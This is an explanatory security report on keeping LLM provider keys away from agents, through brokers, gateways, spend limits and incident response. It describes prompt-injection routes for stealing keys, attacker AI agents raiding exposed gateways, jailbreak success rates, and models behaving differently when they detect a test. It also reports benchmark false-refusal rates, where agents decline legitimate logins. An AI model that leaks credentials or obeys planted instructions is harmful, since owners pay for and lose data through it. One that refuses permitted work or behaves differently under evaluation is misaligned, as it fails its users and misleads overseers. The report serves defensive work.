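The broker must decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a header. The operators therefore either point the agent at the broker's own address or make the sandbox trust a certificate from the broker. Either way, the broker handles every prompt and answer unencrypted, so its logs need the same protection as the employees' documents.

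### Why a secrets manager is not enough

A secrets manager checks which program or machine is requesting a key, but not how the key will be used. A shell command can still read the fetched key from the agent program's environment or memory, or use the server's cloud identity to request the key directly. The secrets manager can't distinguish that request from the agent program's own.

Running shell commands under a separate account keeps them out of the agent program's environment and memory, but often does not stop them from requesting the key. On a cloud server, any local program can normally get the machine's identity from a fixed network address and use it to request the key, so operators would also need a firewall rule to block the commands' access to that address. Even then, the agent program has the key, so debug output or a changed provider address can expose it.

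A provider key that is stored in a secrets manager and injected at run time is still within the application's reach. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* nevertheless recommends this setup as a way to move keys "out of the app's reach." The exposure is much more serious for an agent than for a program that runs only its developers' code, because an agent runs commands that a model has chosen after reading text written by strangers.

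| | Key in the agent's process | Secrets manager | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key is during a model call | Agent program | Agent program | Broker |
| Can a shell command read it? | Yes, in most setups | Yes, in most setups | No, if the sandbox holds |
| Can a caller have it sent to another address? | Yes, if the caller can change the address | Yes, if the caller can change the address | No, if the broker enforces the address |
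| How to replace the key | Change it on every server | Change it once; each program fetches it again | Change it once; agents need no change |
| What an attacker in control of the agent can do | Copy the key and use it anywhere | Copy the key and use it anywhere | Make calls through the broker while in control |

### Four properties of a broker

Kenney and colleagues list four properties a broker should have. Their product, Corvic AI's vault, stores a "connector" for each outside service. The connector contains the service's address, its credentials and the header each credential belongs in. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier.

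1. The agent cannot see the key. Code in the sandbox should not find it in the environment, in files or in the requests it prepares.
2. The key goes only to its declared address. The broker attaches a GitHub token to requests to GitHub and to nothing else.
3. The sandbox has no other cloud identity. Otherwise the agent could use that identity to get around the broker.
4. Operators manage credentials centrally. They can see which connectors are active or expired and can change a key without touching the agent.

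Operators can easily overlook the third property, because a cloud platform may supply an identity without anyone asking for it. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two flaws in Amazon's toolkit for building agents that could let an attacker run commands in an AI sandbox and reach credentials for Amazon's cloud. Amazon sells access to models through that cloud, so an attacker might be able to use those credentials to run models at the owner's expense, even if a broker holds every provider key.

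### Corvic AI's test of its own broker

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. They gave the sandbox one connector at a time and decided the expected result of each probe in advance. They required some probes to succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would pass any test that only checked for leaks.

In the GitHub experiment, code in the sandbox asked GitHub which user was signed in. The code supplied no credential, yet GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so the vault must have added the token. The request the code prepared had no Authorization header, which suggests that the vault added the token outside the code's view. The code could read the file that lists its environment variables, but the file contained no key.

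The researchers checked that credentials went only to their declared addresses by sending requests to three echo services, which return whatever a request contains. None returned an Authorization header or anything that looked like a token. OpenAI's API also returned a missing-authentication error while the GitHub connector was attached.

All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but in the other experiment, the connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics, did not work. The vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so it rejected the request. The researchers scored working connections separately from security, so this failure does not reduce the 16 passes. No key leaked, but an operator in a hurry might react to such a failure by putting the key back in the agent's environment. Operators should therefore test each connector before deleting the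 old key, and delete that key as soon as the connector works.

The passed tests don't cover all four properties, because none of the seven groups of probes tests central management. Only one of the two connectors completed an authenticated call, and neither held a key for a model provider. The search for leaked keys relied on common formats and suspicious variable names, so it could have missed an unusual key.

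Kenney and colleagues also list attacks they did not test: redirects, which could carry a key from an approved address to another one; DNS rebinding, in which an approved name starts to point to a different server; and approved services taken over by an attacker. They did not verify how the vault encrypts stored keys, how it separates one customer from another, or whether its audit log is complete. A buyer would need answers on all of these, because a fault in the vault could expose every key in it.

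### NVIDIA's NemoClaw

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's software for running agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, inside a sandbox. It uses a second NVIDIA program, OpenShell, as the broker. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* and NVIDIA's *Architecture* describe a sequence designed specifically for provider keys:

1. During setup, the operator enters the provider key, and NemoClaw registers it in OpenShell's credential store, outside the sandbox.
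2. The agent receives a placeholder and calls the provider's normal address with it.
3. OpenShell intercepts the request and checks the destination, the program that sent it and the path, which is the part of the address that selects a function of the API.
4. If the request passes, OpenShell replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.

If the agent prints its environment, the attacker gets only the placeholder, which the provider will not accept.

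The path check can also limit what the agent can do with a powerful key, such as an OpenAI service account key with its default permissions. If the broker allows only the path for model calls, an attacker who controls the agent cannot use the key to list uploaded files. NVIDIA does not specify which paths it allows for each provider, so operators who rely on this limit should check the policy.

Checking which program sends a request is useful but easier to get around. The check can stop a web request that the model makes from the shell, because the request doesn't come from the approved program. But if the approved program is a general interpreter such as Node.js or Python, a script that runs in the same interpreter might pass.

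NemoClaw also has a partial defence against DNS rebinding. When an operator connects a custom address directly, OpenShell records the network addresses it may use, so a later change to where the name points cannot redirect the key. At startup, if the record of which provider belongs to a sandbox is missing or contradictory, NemoClaw stops instead of falling back to a connection that several sandboxes share.

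The broker controls only the traffic that passes through it. A March 2026 version of NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* explained that when code in the sandbox called an outside model service directly, only the network policy applied. If the policy allowed that service, an attacker could plant instructions containing their own API key, and the agent might use it to send the company's documents to the attacker's account there. Operators can prevent this by blocking direct calls to model services or by having the broker replace every incoming key, not just placeholders.

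In NemoClaw's standard layout, the credential store and the sandbox run on one machine in the same container, so code that escaped from the sandbox might reach the keys. A broker on a separate machine would be safer for an assistant that reads mail from strangers. NVIDIA's pages describe how the product should work but report no test comparable to Corvic AI's.

### What an attacker can still do

An attacker who controls the agent can spend money through a broker without seeing the key. The broker receives a normal request from an approved sandbox to an approved address and adds the key. It cannot distinguish a request to summarize a supplier contract from a request for the attacker's own work.

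When a broker on another machine holds the key, an attacker has to keep using the agent to make calls. In the METR incident, the attacker copied the key and no longer needed the researcher's dashboard. With a broker, each of the attacker's calls would have had to go through the researcher's server, and shutting down that server would have ended the spending. The attacker might still have run up a large bill first, because the login they added to the server gave them a way to keep making calls.

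A broker also does not reduce what a credential is allowed to do. If the assistant's mail connector can send from all 200 mailboxes, an attacker can have the agent send mail from any of them. Kenney and colleagues put rough numbers on this by rating the likelihood and the impact of eight threats from one to five and multiplying the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
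| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong address | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The vault's makers estimated these scores rather than measuring them. The order is still plausible, because the vault removes the key from places where an attacker could find it but does not decide which actions are legitimate. The low score for pasted secrets seems optimistic. A vault gives employees a better place to keep a key, but someone can still paste one into the chat unless the page blocks it.

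To limit the remaining damage, operators need to give each connector the narrowest permissions the service offers and check actions with ordinary code. Kenney and colleagues suggest checking the user's rights and each request's method, path and volume, and requiring approval for expensive calls.

### Many keys in one place

A common objection to brokers and AI gateways is that they gather many keys in one place, so a single break-in exposes all of them. Experience partly supports this. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to the secrets its customers had stored for their applications and advised them to replace their credentials. In autumn 2026 there was also direct evidence that attackers look for gateways to get the keys inside.

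#### The ARTEX campaign

ARTEX is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test a company's security by simulating attacks. Criminals adopted it within months of its release in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The developer removed the code, but copies and modified versions continued to circulate.

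Moses, Amazon's head of information security, described one use of the tool in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents*, published on 13 November 2026. From 3 October to 5 November, some of Amazon's decoy servers posed as services that run language models, and the attackers' agents sent their own model calls to them. Since an agent sends its whole conversation with each call, Amazon received the agents' instructions, the tools they had used and what they had found.

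Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) gives a detailed account of the findings. One campaign was after provider keys and worked roughly like this:

1. The agents looked for AI applications on the public internet, using scanning services, certificate logs, code repositories, software packages and Telegram channels.
2. They tried to get in through unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages with no login, default passwords and known flaws.
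3. They extracted the provider keys stored inside and tested them.
4. They added the keys that worked to a shared pool, which powered the attackers' own model calls, including further searches for keys.

The targets included gateways, such as LiteLLM and One API, and tools for building AI applications, such as Dify, Langflow and Open WebUI. The agents graded a lead as level 1, a key they had used to make a successful call as level 2, and a find of measurable value, such as readable data or a balance to spend, as level 3. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value.

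*Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) also reports that stolen keys powered the attackers' agents. Stolen keys make each new search cheaper, so even a small company's gateway is worth an attacker's time. The use of certificate logs also makes METR's theory about how its attacker found the dashboard more plausible, though nothing links the two cases.

Amazon's records of "hundreds of targets" come from decoys rather than victims' investigations, so they do not establish how many companies lost keys. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoys also recorded a rise of about 800% in attempted attacks on AI systems over six months, though most of those attempts may have failed.

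#### Other attacks on AI servers

The security company Sekoia ran a decoy server with Flowise, a tool for connecting language models to databases and other services. *A honeypot's tale* (October 2026) describes an attacker who stole the decoy's credentials and also tried to use its AI agent to plan attacks, submitting reconnaissance material about real targets. An attacker can therefore get both keys and free model calls from a server like this. Hiding the keys in a broker would prevent their theft, but an attacker could still misuse the agent.

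Attackers have also broken into real gateways. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft security article, examines attacks on exposed AI servers. On a LiteLLM gateway, the attackers collected secrets from the running program, copied data from its database, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and set up ways to get back in.

### Whether the concentration is worth it

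Suppose a company has ten applications, each with its own provider key on its own server, and each server has a 5% chance of a break-in during a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one key is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and the average loss is half a key per year. If all ten keys are instead on one gateway that also has a 5% chance of a break-in, the average loss is the same, but the company loses either no keys or all ten. The gateway reduces the average loss only if it is harder to break into than a typical application server.

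A gateway can be much harder to break into than the assistant's server, which has to run commands chosen by a model that reads outsiders' mail. The gateway only has to accept requests, add keys and forward the requests to a few known addresses. But a gateway with a public administration page and its default password is easier to break into than most agents, and it holds more keys.

Isolating the gateway therefore matters most. It should run on its own machine, with no agent or shell tool on it. It should accept connections only from the company's applications, and its firewall should let it contact only the model providers and any other services it needs. If an attacker gets in, the firewall makes it harder to send the keys out.

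The administration page should never be on the public internet. Application Security Standards recommends a VPN or private network and, if the gateway must be public, exposing only the part that takes model requests. Operators should also finish the installation and change the default master key before connecting the server to any network, since ARTEX's agents looked for unfinished installations and default keys. If a gateway has ever been on the internet with weak settings, Digital Matters advises replacing every provider key behind it.

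Updating to Langflow 1.3.0 and RAGFlow 0.25.0 closes the flaws that the ARTEX agents tried to exploit in those programs. By mid-November, no developer had named a version that fixed a login bypass in One API and related gateways, so their users had to rely on keeping the server private. An update can itself be malicious, like the LiteLLM release that reached users through the normal download site in October 2026. Operators can reduce that risk by specifying an exact version and waiting a day before installing any update that isn't an urgent security fix.

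Separate keys for each application make it easier to contain a theft of only some of them. The gateway issues each application its own credential, so operators can cancel one without interrupting the rest. The company can also use a different provider key for each application, with only the permissions that application needs. Separate provider keys do not help if an attacker takes everything on the gateway, so a company with one especially powerful key should keep it on another gateway or off shared servers entirely.

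Microsoft's article also recommends listing exposed AI management pages and watching for commands run on the gateway itself. A gateway rarely needs to open a shell, so a command there is a much clearer warning than one on the assistant's server, where the agent routinely runs commands.

For the assistant used by 200 employees, a small private gateway is probably worth the added concentration of risk, even if it holds only one provider key. The shell tool can no longer read that key, and attackers have fewer ways into the gateway than into the agent's server. A team that cannot maintain a separate server may do better to keep a provider key with narrow permissions and a low spending limit in a secrets manager, and to confine shell commands to a sandbox that has no cloud identity.

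### Short-lived credentials instead of stored keys

With some providers, the gateway does not have to store a permanent key. With workload identity federation, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer, it would get temporary access as follows:

1. The cloud platform issues the gateway a signed token that identifies it and expires soon.
2. The gateway presents this token to the model provider.
3. The provider checks the signature, and checks the token against a rule the company has set about which programs may use which service account.
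4. The provider returns an access token, which the gateway adds to model requests in place of a key.
5. Before the access token expires, the gateway repeats the exchange.

A file copied from the gateway, or an old backup of its database, then contains no permanent provider key. If a thief copied an access token that lasts one hour and then lost access to the gateway, they could run up about $1,200 in charges before the token expired, at the average rate in the METR theft.

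However, an attacker who stays on the gateway can keep getting new tokens. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes an attack on a LiteLLM server in Amazon's cloud. The server reached models on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, through an instance profile, which gives a virtual server temporary credentials. The attackers used the server to mine cryptocurrency, but anyone in control of it could probably have used the models too. Isolating the gateway is therefore just as important when its credentials are short-lived.

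A cloud server's credentials also need protection from requests that an attacker tricks the server into making. The ARTEX agents tried this method to reach the network address where a cloud server obtains its credentials. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*, Amazon advises customers to keep long-term access keys out of application configurations and to require IMDSv2, the newer version of that credential service. IMDSv2 requires a program to request a session token first, using a type of request that attackers often cannot trick a server into making. A shell command can easily make that request, so IMDSv2 does not protect credentials on a server where the agent has a shell.

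For the same reason, the identity should belong to the gateway, not the agent's sandbox. If the sandbox can perform the exchange, an attacker can lead the model to request an access token and print it. A secrets manager has the same weakness, although the stolen token expires sooner.

After switching to short-lived credentials, operators still have to revoke the old key with the provider and remove every copy. Otherwise a client library may keep using the key from an old environment variable without anyone noticing.

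## Limiting and detecting the use of a stolen key

A well-isolated gateway makes theft of the provider key less likely but not impossible, so operators also need to limit how much a thief could spend. The security company Sysdig first identified LLMjacking in May 2024, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*. By late 2026 it had become a business in which some criminals stole access to models and others resold it.

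### What thieves do with keys

The largest published losses come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated that year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some of these attacks ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut off the attackers. Companies usually call in a firm like Mandiant for serious incidents, so a typical theft probably costs less.

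The resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", collect stolen access from many victims and sell it to subscribers. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is roughly $125,000 an hour, about 100 times the average rate in the METR theft.

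Other buyers want the keys for their own attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool sold on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and gives the tool a list of targets. The key's owner pays for the attack, and the provider's records link it to the owner's account.

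### How quickly thieves use a key

The blogger hrbrmstr and a colleague run decoy servers, where in August 2026 they placed files that seemed to contain Amazon cloud credentials. The credentials had no permissions, but any attempt to use one set off an alert. hrbrmstr (2026) reports in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* that a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets on 29 August and within ten seconds was using them to call the cheapest of Amazon's own Nova models on Bedrock. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, also within ten seconds.

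The thief's script also looked for the files where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools keep their settings and keys. The decoys contained only Amazon credentials, so the study did not measure how quickly thieves try a stolen OpenAI or Anthropic key. But a script can test one just as fast, because that also takes a single call.

In December 2026 Amazon described an intruder that did much more than test a credential. Amazon had set up a decoy MCP server with tools that appeared to return cloud credentials and run commands. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, gives this sequence:

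1. The intruder asked for the list of tools and picked out the one that returned credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions.
2. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection over SSH.
3. Over 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions. It created scheduled jobs so that it could keep its access, listed storage and user accounts, and requested an API key for Bedrock.

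Amazon judged "with moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, though a carefully written script could have been as fast.

Nobody can revoke a key by hand within ten seconds, but the first calls are often only tests and most of the spending comes later, so a quick response can still prevent most of the loss.

### Estimating the loss

Let $r$ be the thief's rate of spending, $t_d$ the time until somebody detects the theft and $t_r$ the further time until the key stops working. Without a limit, the loss is

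$$L = r\,(t_d + t_r)$$

A hard limit, which makes the provider refuse further calls, puts a ceiling on this. If $H$ is the amount left under the limit and $\delta$ is the provider's delay in enforcing it, then

$$L = \min\big(r\,(t_d + t_r),\; H + r\,\delta\big)$$

The table applies these formulas to the assistant for 200 employees, using the average rate in the METR theft and the rate in the Jet Night case. The daily limit is $200, which is generous for a budget of $4,000 a month. The enforcement delay is ten minutes, about what Google states for its own caps.

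| Case | Thief spends $1,200 an hour | Thief spends $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, and nobody notices for three weeks | About $600,000 | $1 million in the first eight hours, and rising |
| Alert only, in working hours; key revoked after 75 minutes | $1,500 | About $156,000 |
| Alert only, at night; key revoked after 12 hours | $14,400 | $1.5 million |
| Hard daily limit of $200 | $400 a day | About $21,000 a day |

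An alert is enough against the slower thief if somebody is awake to read it, but the faster thief runs up a six-figure bill even if somebody responds within 75 minutes.

The hard limit works far better, but almost all of the $21,000 is spent during the ten-minute delay, so lowering the limit from $200 to $100 would hardly change the loss. To reduce it, the operators have to reduce $r$ with a rate limit on requests or tokens per minute. A rate limit that kept spending below $100 an hour would let the thief spend only about $17 during the delay. Rate limits are not set in dollars, so the operators have to calculate the maximum hourly spending from the model's price.

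Because a daily limit resets, the thief can spend the same amount again each day until someone revokes the key, so the operators still need an alert.

### Hard limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI offers both spending alerts and hard limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, calls continue after an alert but fail once spending reaches a hard limit, until the next month or until somebody raises or removes the limit. A customer can set a hard limit for the whole organisation or for one project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists an error for a key that has reached its own monthly limit, so a single key can have one too.

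Anthropic introduced workspaces in September 2024, with custom spend and rate limits for each one (Anthropic, 2024). An organisation can have up to 100 workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, so a company can give each application its own.

Each of Google's caps covers one service, such as the Gemini API, in one project. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says the caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that the customer is responsible for charges during it. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the caps use list prices and ignore credits, so an organisation using free credits, as METR was when it had no way to limit its key, would still reach the cap. Google also caps billing accounts by tier. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which copied Google's billing guide in June, lists a cap of $250 for the first paid tier.

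| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to separate applications | Projects | Workspaces | Projects |
| Where to set a spending limit | Organisation, project or key | Workspace | One service in one project |
| Rate limits | For each model in a project | For each model in a workspace | Depend on the account's tier |

The OpenAI and Google limits are monthly. Operators can approximate a daily limit by setting the monthly one each morning to the amount already spent that month plus one day's allowance. The program that does this needs permission to change the limit, so it should run where the agent cannot reach it. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents that one request made with an administrative key can delete the organisation's hard limit, so a thief who found such a key could remove the limit.

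The employees' budgets on the company's own gateway cannot replace the provider's limits, because a thief with the provider key can bypass the gateway.

Operators should test a spending limit before relying on it, because its effect can change. In May 2024, OpenAI stated on its settings page that it would reject further requests once a project reached its monthly limit (Willison, 2024). A customer later exceeded a $1 limit on a test project and reported in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that the limits were no longer hard. OpenAI now has a separate switch, "Enforce a hard limit", and unless it is on, the limit only triggers alerts. A test needs only a spare project, a very small limit and enough calls to exceed it.

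### The cost of a hard limit

An attacker can use up a hard limit to stop the service. An attacker spending $1,200 an hour would use up the assistant's $200 daily limit in ten minutes, and all 200 employees would lose the assistant for the rest of the day. A monthly limit of $4,000 would last three hours and 20 minutes, and the assistant could then be out of service for weeks.

Even without the key, anyone who can send the assistant requests, or email that it reads, may be able to make it do expensive work. The employee budgets described earlier are the best protection, because they limit each caller to a small share of the total. OpenAI's own rate limits cannot do this because, according to OpenAI, they apply to organisations and projects, not individual users.

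Limits can also stop a service by mistake. A customer reported in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini had rejected calls for about 15 hours even though the project had used less than half of its cap. This is one customer's account, and the cause is unclear from the post.

When a limit stops an important service, operators are under pressure to remove it quickly. On Google Cloud, a cap that is lifted manually does not trigger again that month unless its amount is also increased. If the thief still has the key, lifting the cap without raising it allows unlimited spending until the end of the month. Operators should revoke the key first, then lift the cap and raise it by a fixed amount.

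A hard limit is worth having for the assistant, because the employees can work without the assistant for a day. A hospital or an emergency service might reasonably set the limit much higher, at the point where the bill would do more harm than an outage, and pay somebody to answer alerts at night.

### Restricting the key

Other restrictions reduce what a thief can do before anyone responds, and most of them cost little.

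#### A key for each application

If each of the company's ten applications has its own key, the operators can revoke one key without stopping the other applications. They can also notice a theft sooner, because one application's normal usage is more regular than the combined usage of all ten.

Each application's key should be in its own project or workspace, not just have its own name. At OpenAI, for example, a project's hard limit applies to all calls billed to that project, so a thief with one application's key could use up the limit shared by every application in the project.

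#### Expiry

A key that expires limits $t_d + t_r$ even if nobody notices the theft. hrbrmstr points out that replacing the key every night is too slow to prevent serious losses. A thief who copied a key at 9 a.m. could use it for 15 hours before the company replaced it at midnight, which would cost $18,000 at the METR rate. A one-hour token from workload identity federation is much better, but a thief could still spend $125,000 with it at the Jet Night rate, so it also needs a spending limit and a rate limit.

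#### Network addresses

If a provider can restrict a key to certain network addresses, the operators should allow only the gateway's. An attacker who copies the key to another machine cannot use it there. The restriction does not help if the attacker makes calls from the gateway itself.

Blocking suspicious addresses is a poor substitute. The thief in hrbrmstr's study used six machines in six days, all rented from Google's cloud, where many legitimate programs also run. Domain names in the logs can also be misleading. In one attack Google describes, the thief registered a domain that looked like one of the victim's internal servers and used it to pass the company's model access to a reseller.

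#### Models

If the assistant uses only one inexpensive model, the operators can set very low rate limits for all the others. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* shows how to do this for individual models in a project, and Anthropic has a similar setting for each workspace. The key is then less attractive to a service like Jet Night, which advertises the most advanced models. A thief can still use the assistant's model, so the operators also need a spending limit.

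### Alarms that do not depend on the amount

A spend alert goes off only after a thief has spent money, and it can miss the requests a thief first makes to test the key. According to Markovic, one group that collected keys from public GitHub repositories tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Operators can catch such a test by looking for any call, however small, that is missing from the gateway's log, or for the first use of an unfamiliar model.

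A decoy key gives an even clearer warning. It looks real but has no permissions or legitimate use, so any attempt to use it means somebody has read the place where it was stored. The cloud credentials in hrbrmstr's study had a policy that denied every action, so the thief got nothing from them. The assistant's operators could put a decoy in an environment variable or a configuration file that the shell tool can read. Thieves may test what they find within seconds, so the alarm could go off before they finish searching the server.

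Zeltser proposes a decoy for attackers who search an agent's settings. The operator adds a false entry to the agent's list of MCP servers. The entry points to a monitored server with tempting tools, and anyone who connects to it triggers an alert. The operator has to make sure that the agent itself never contacts the decoy, or they will get false alerts and soon learn to ignore them all.

Because a decoy has no legitimate use, its alarm can safely trigger an automatic response, such as disabling the real provider key. An occasional false alarm would interrupt the assistant, but a person who has to read a message, sign in and find the right key could easily take 15 minutes to disable it. At $125,000 an hour, that delay costs about $31,000.

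Decoys cannot detect every theft. An attacker who gets the agent to print one particular variable, or who redirects a model call to another server, may obtain the real key without touching the decoy.

### What to do after a theft

The order of the response matters because the thief may still be spending money and may still have access to the server.

1. **Revoke the key.** At the Jet Night rate, every minute of investigation before this step costs about $2,000. Anthropic's console can either disable a key or delete it permanently, and disabling it is enough to start with. The operators should then make a call with the old key and confirm that the provider refuses it, since a plan to revoke a key is not enough, as LiteLLM learned from the master key it left active. The bill is a poor guide at this stage, because Google's cost reports can be more than a day behind. One developer saw charges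 rise by $200 in 20 minutes after deleting every key, as PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports.

2. **Find the source.** The operators should stop the agent, copy the server's disk and logs, and work out which of the four routes the attacker used. If they put a new key in the same place before closing the route, the thief can take that one too. An urgent service can run with a new key on a clean machine in the meantime.

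3. **Replace every credential on the machine.** The attacker may have read all of them, even if only the provider key shows signs of use. For the assistant, this includes the credentials for the document store and the mail system, the server's cloud identity, any SSH keys and the login for the gateway. The operators should issue the replacements from another computer, because an attacker who is still on the server could copy them as they arrive.

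4. **Check for continued access.** The METR attacker added an SSH key, and the intruder on Amazon's decoy repeatedly used scheduled jobs to keep its access, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*. That intruder also asked for a new Bedrock key. A thief who obtains cloud credentials may therefore create further keys that keep working after the company revokes the original. The operators should look for keys, accounts and scheduled jobs that nobody recognises, and check that their spending limits are still in place. Rebuilding the server from a clean copy is safer than trying to remove every change.

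5. **Tell the provider.** The provider can see calls that never passed through the company's systems, including the addresses they came from. It also needs to know that a thief made them, in case the thief used the key to attack others. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* asks customers who contact support to give the time of a problem with the time zone and any request IDs, and to remove sensitive information from screenshots. If the operators cannot revoke the key themselves, for example because the attacker has locked them out of the account, they should contact the provider first.

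## Testing whether the deployment protects its keys

The assistant's operators can test their defences by checking whether the provider key would stay safe if the model did everything an attacker wanted. This is more useful than asking the assistant for the key and seeing whether it refuses. A refusal is weak evidence that the key is safe, because a model's output is partly random and the model may comply if it gets the same request again.

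### Why a refusal is not a boundary

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt makes the agent leak its key. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of another, the probability of at least one leak in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attacker needs only one success, and a script can make 100 attempts quickly.

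Leaks this rare are also hard to find by testing. If the true leak rate were 1%, the operators would still have a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of seeing no leak in 300 attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 attempts without a leak therefore cannot rule out a rate of almost 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a leak.

Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose nine of ten deployments never leak their keys and the tenth leaks in 10% of attempts, so the average leak rate is 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one deployment chosen at random succeeds about 10% of the time, compared with 63% if every attempt independently had a 1% chance of success. But if the attacker chooses the weak deployment, its owner will almost certainly lose the key.

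Published tests differ in both directions from the formula, which assumes independent attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attack success rates against a model from November 2025 rose more slowly than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks and let the attacker revise a failed injection up to 63 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for a fixed collection of attacks.

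| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Prediction if independent | Actual success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64, revised | 73% | 31% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64, revised | 27% | 65% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 after one attempt but was much weaker against an attacker who adapted. But adapting does not always help the attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that in early experiments on jailbreaks, not stolen keys, ten adaptive attempts did no better than ten independent repeats of the first attempt.

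Fable 5.1's low attack success rates also depended on the attacker. When Anthropic used a stronger attacking program on coding tasks, the share of successful attempts rose from about 9% to 57%, and in 38 of 40 scenarios at least one of 200 attempts worked. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because the program had trained on the same scenarios. All the successes came when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an operator who tests one model's refusals may be relying on another model in practice.

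A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said little about how the behaviour changed, so a model that refuses in a test may not refuse in real use.

A control outside the model doesn't depend on the model refusing an attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models with a program that compared each proposed action with the user's task. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, but the program let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapted might succeed more often. A gateway on a separate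 machine protects a provider key better than such a program does, because the agent doesn't have the key and so can't print it.

### What CredLeakBench measures

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents give credentials to deceptive websites. Seven models received invented passwords and personal details for 15 fictional services, along with tools for opening pages, submitting forms and answering email.

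The benchmark has two main settings. In the 512 directed scenarios, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in to a named service. In the 256 autonomous scenarios, the user asks the agent only to sort an inbox, where one message may lead to a login page. Half of the scenarios in each setting involve phishing, and each of these has a legitimate counterpart for the same service.

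A leak means that the agent submitted stored information to an unauthorised page. A false refusal means that it submitted nothing on a legitimate one. The researchers took both from a record of what the pages received, not from the agent's account of what it had done. They ran each model three times, with these average results:

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
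|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
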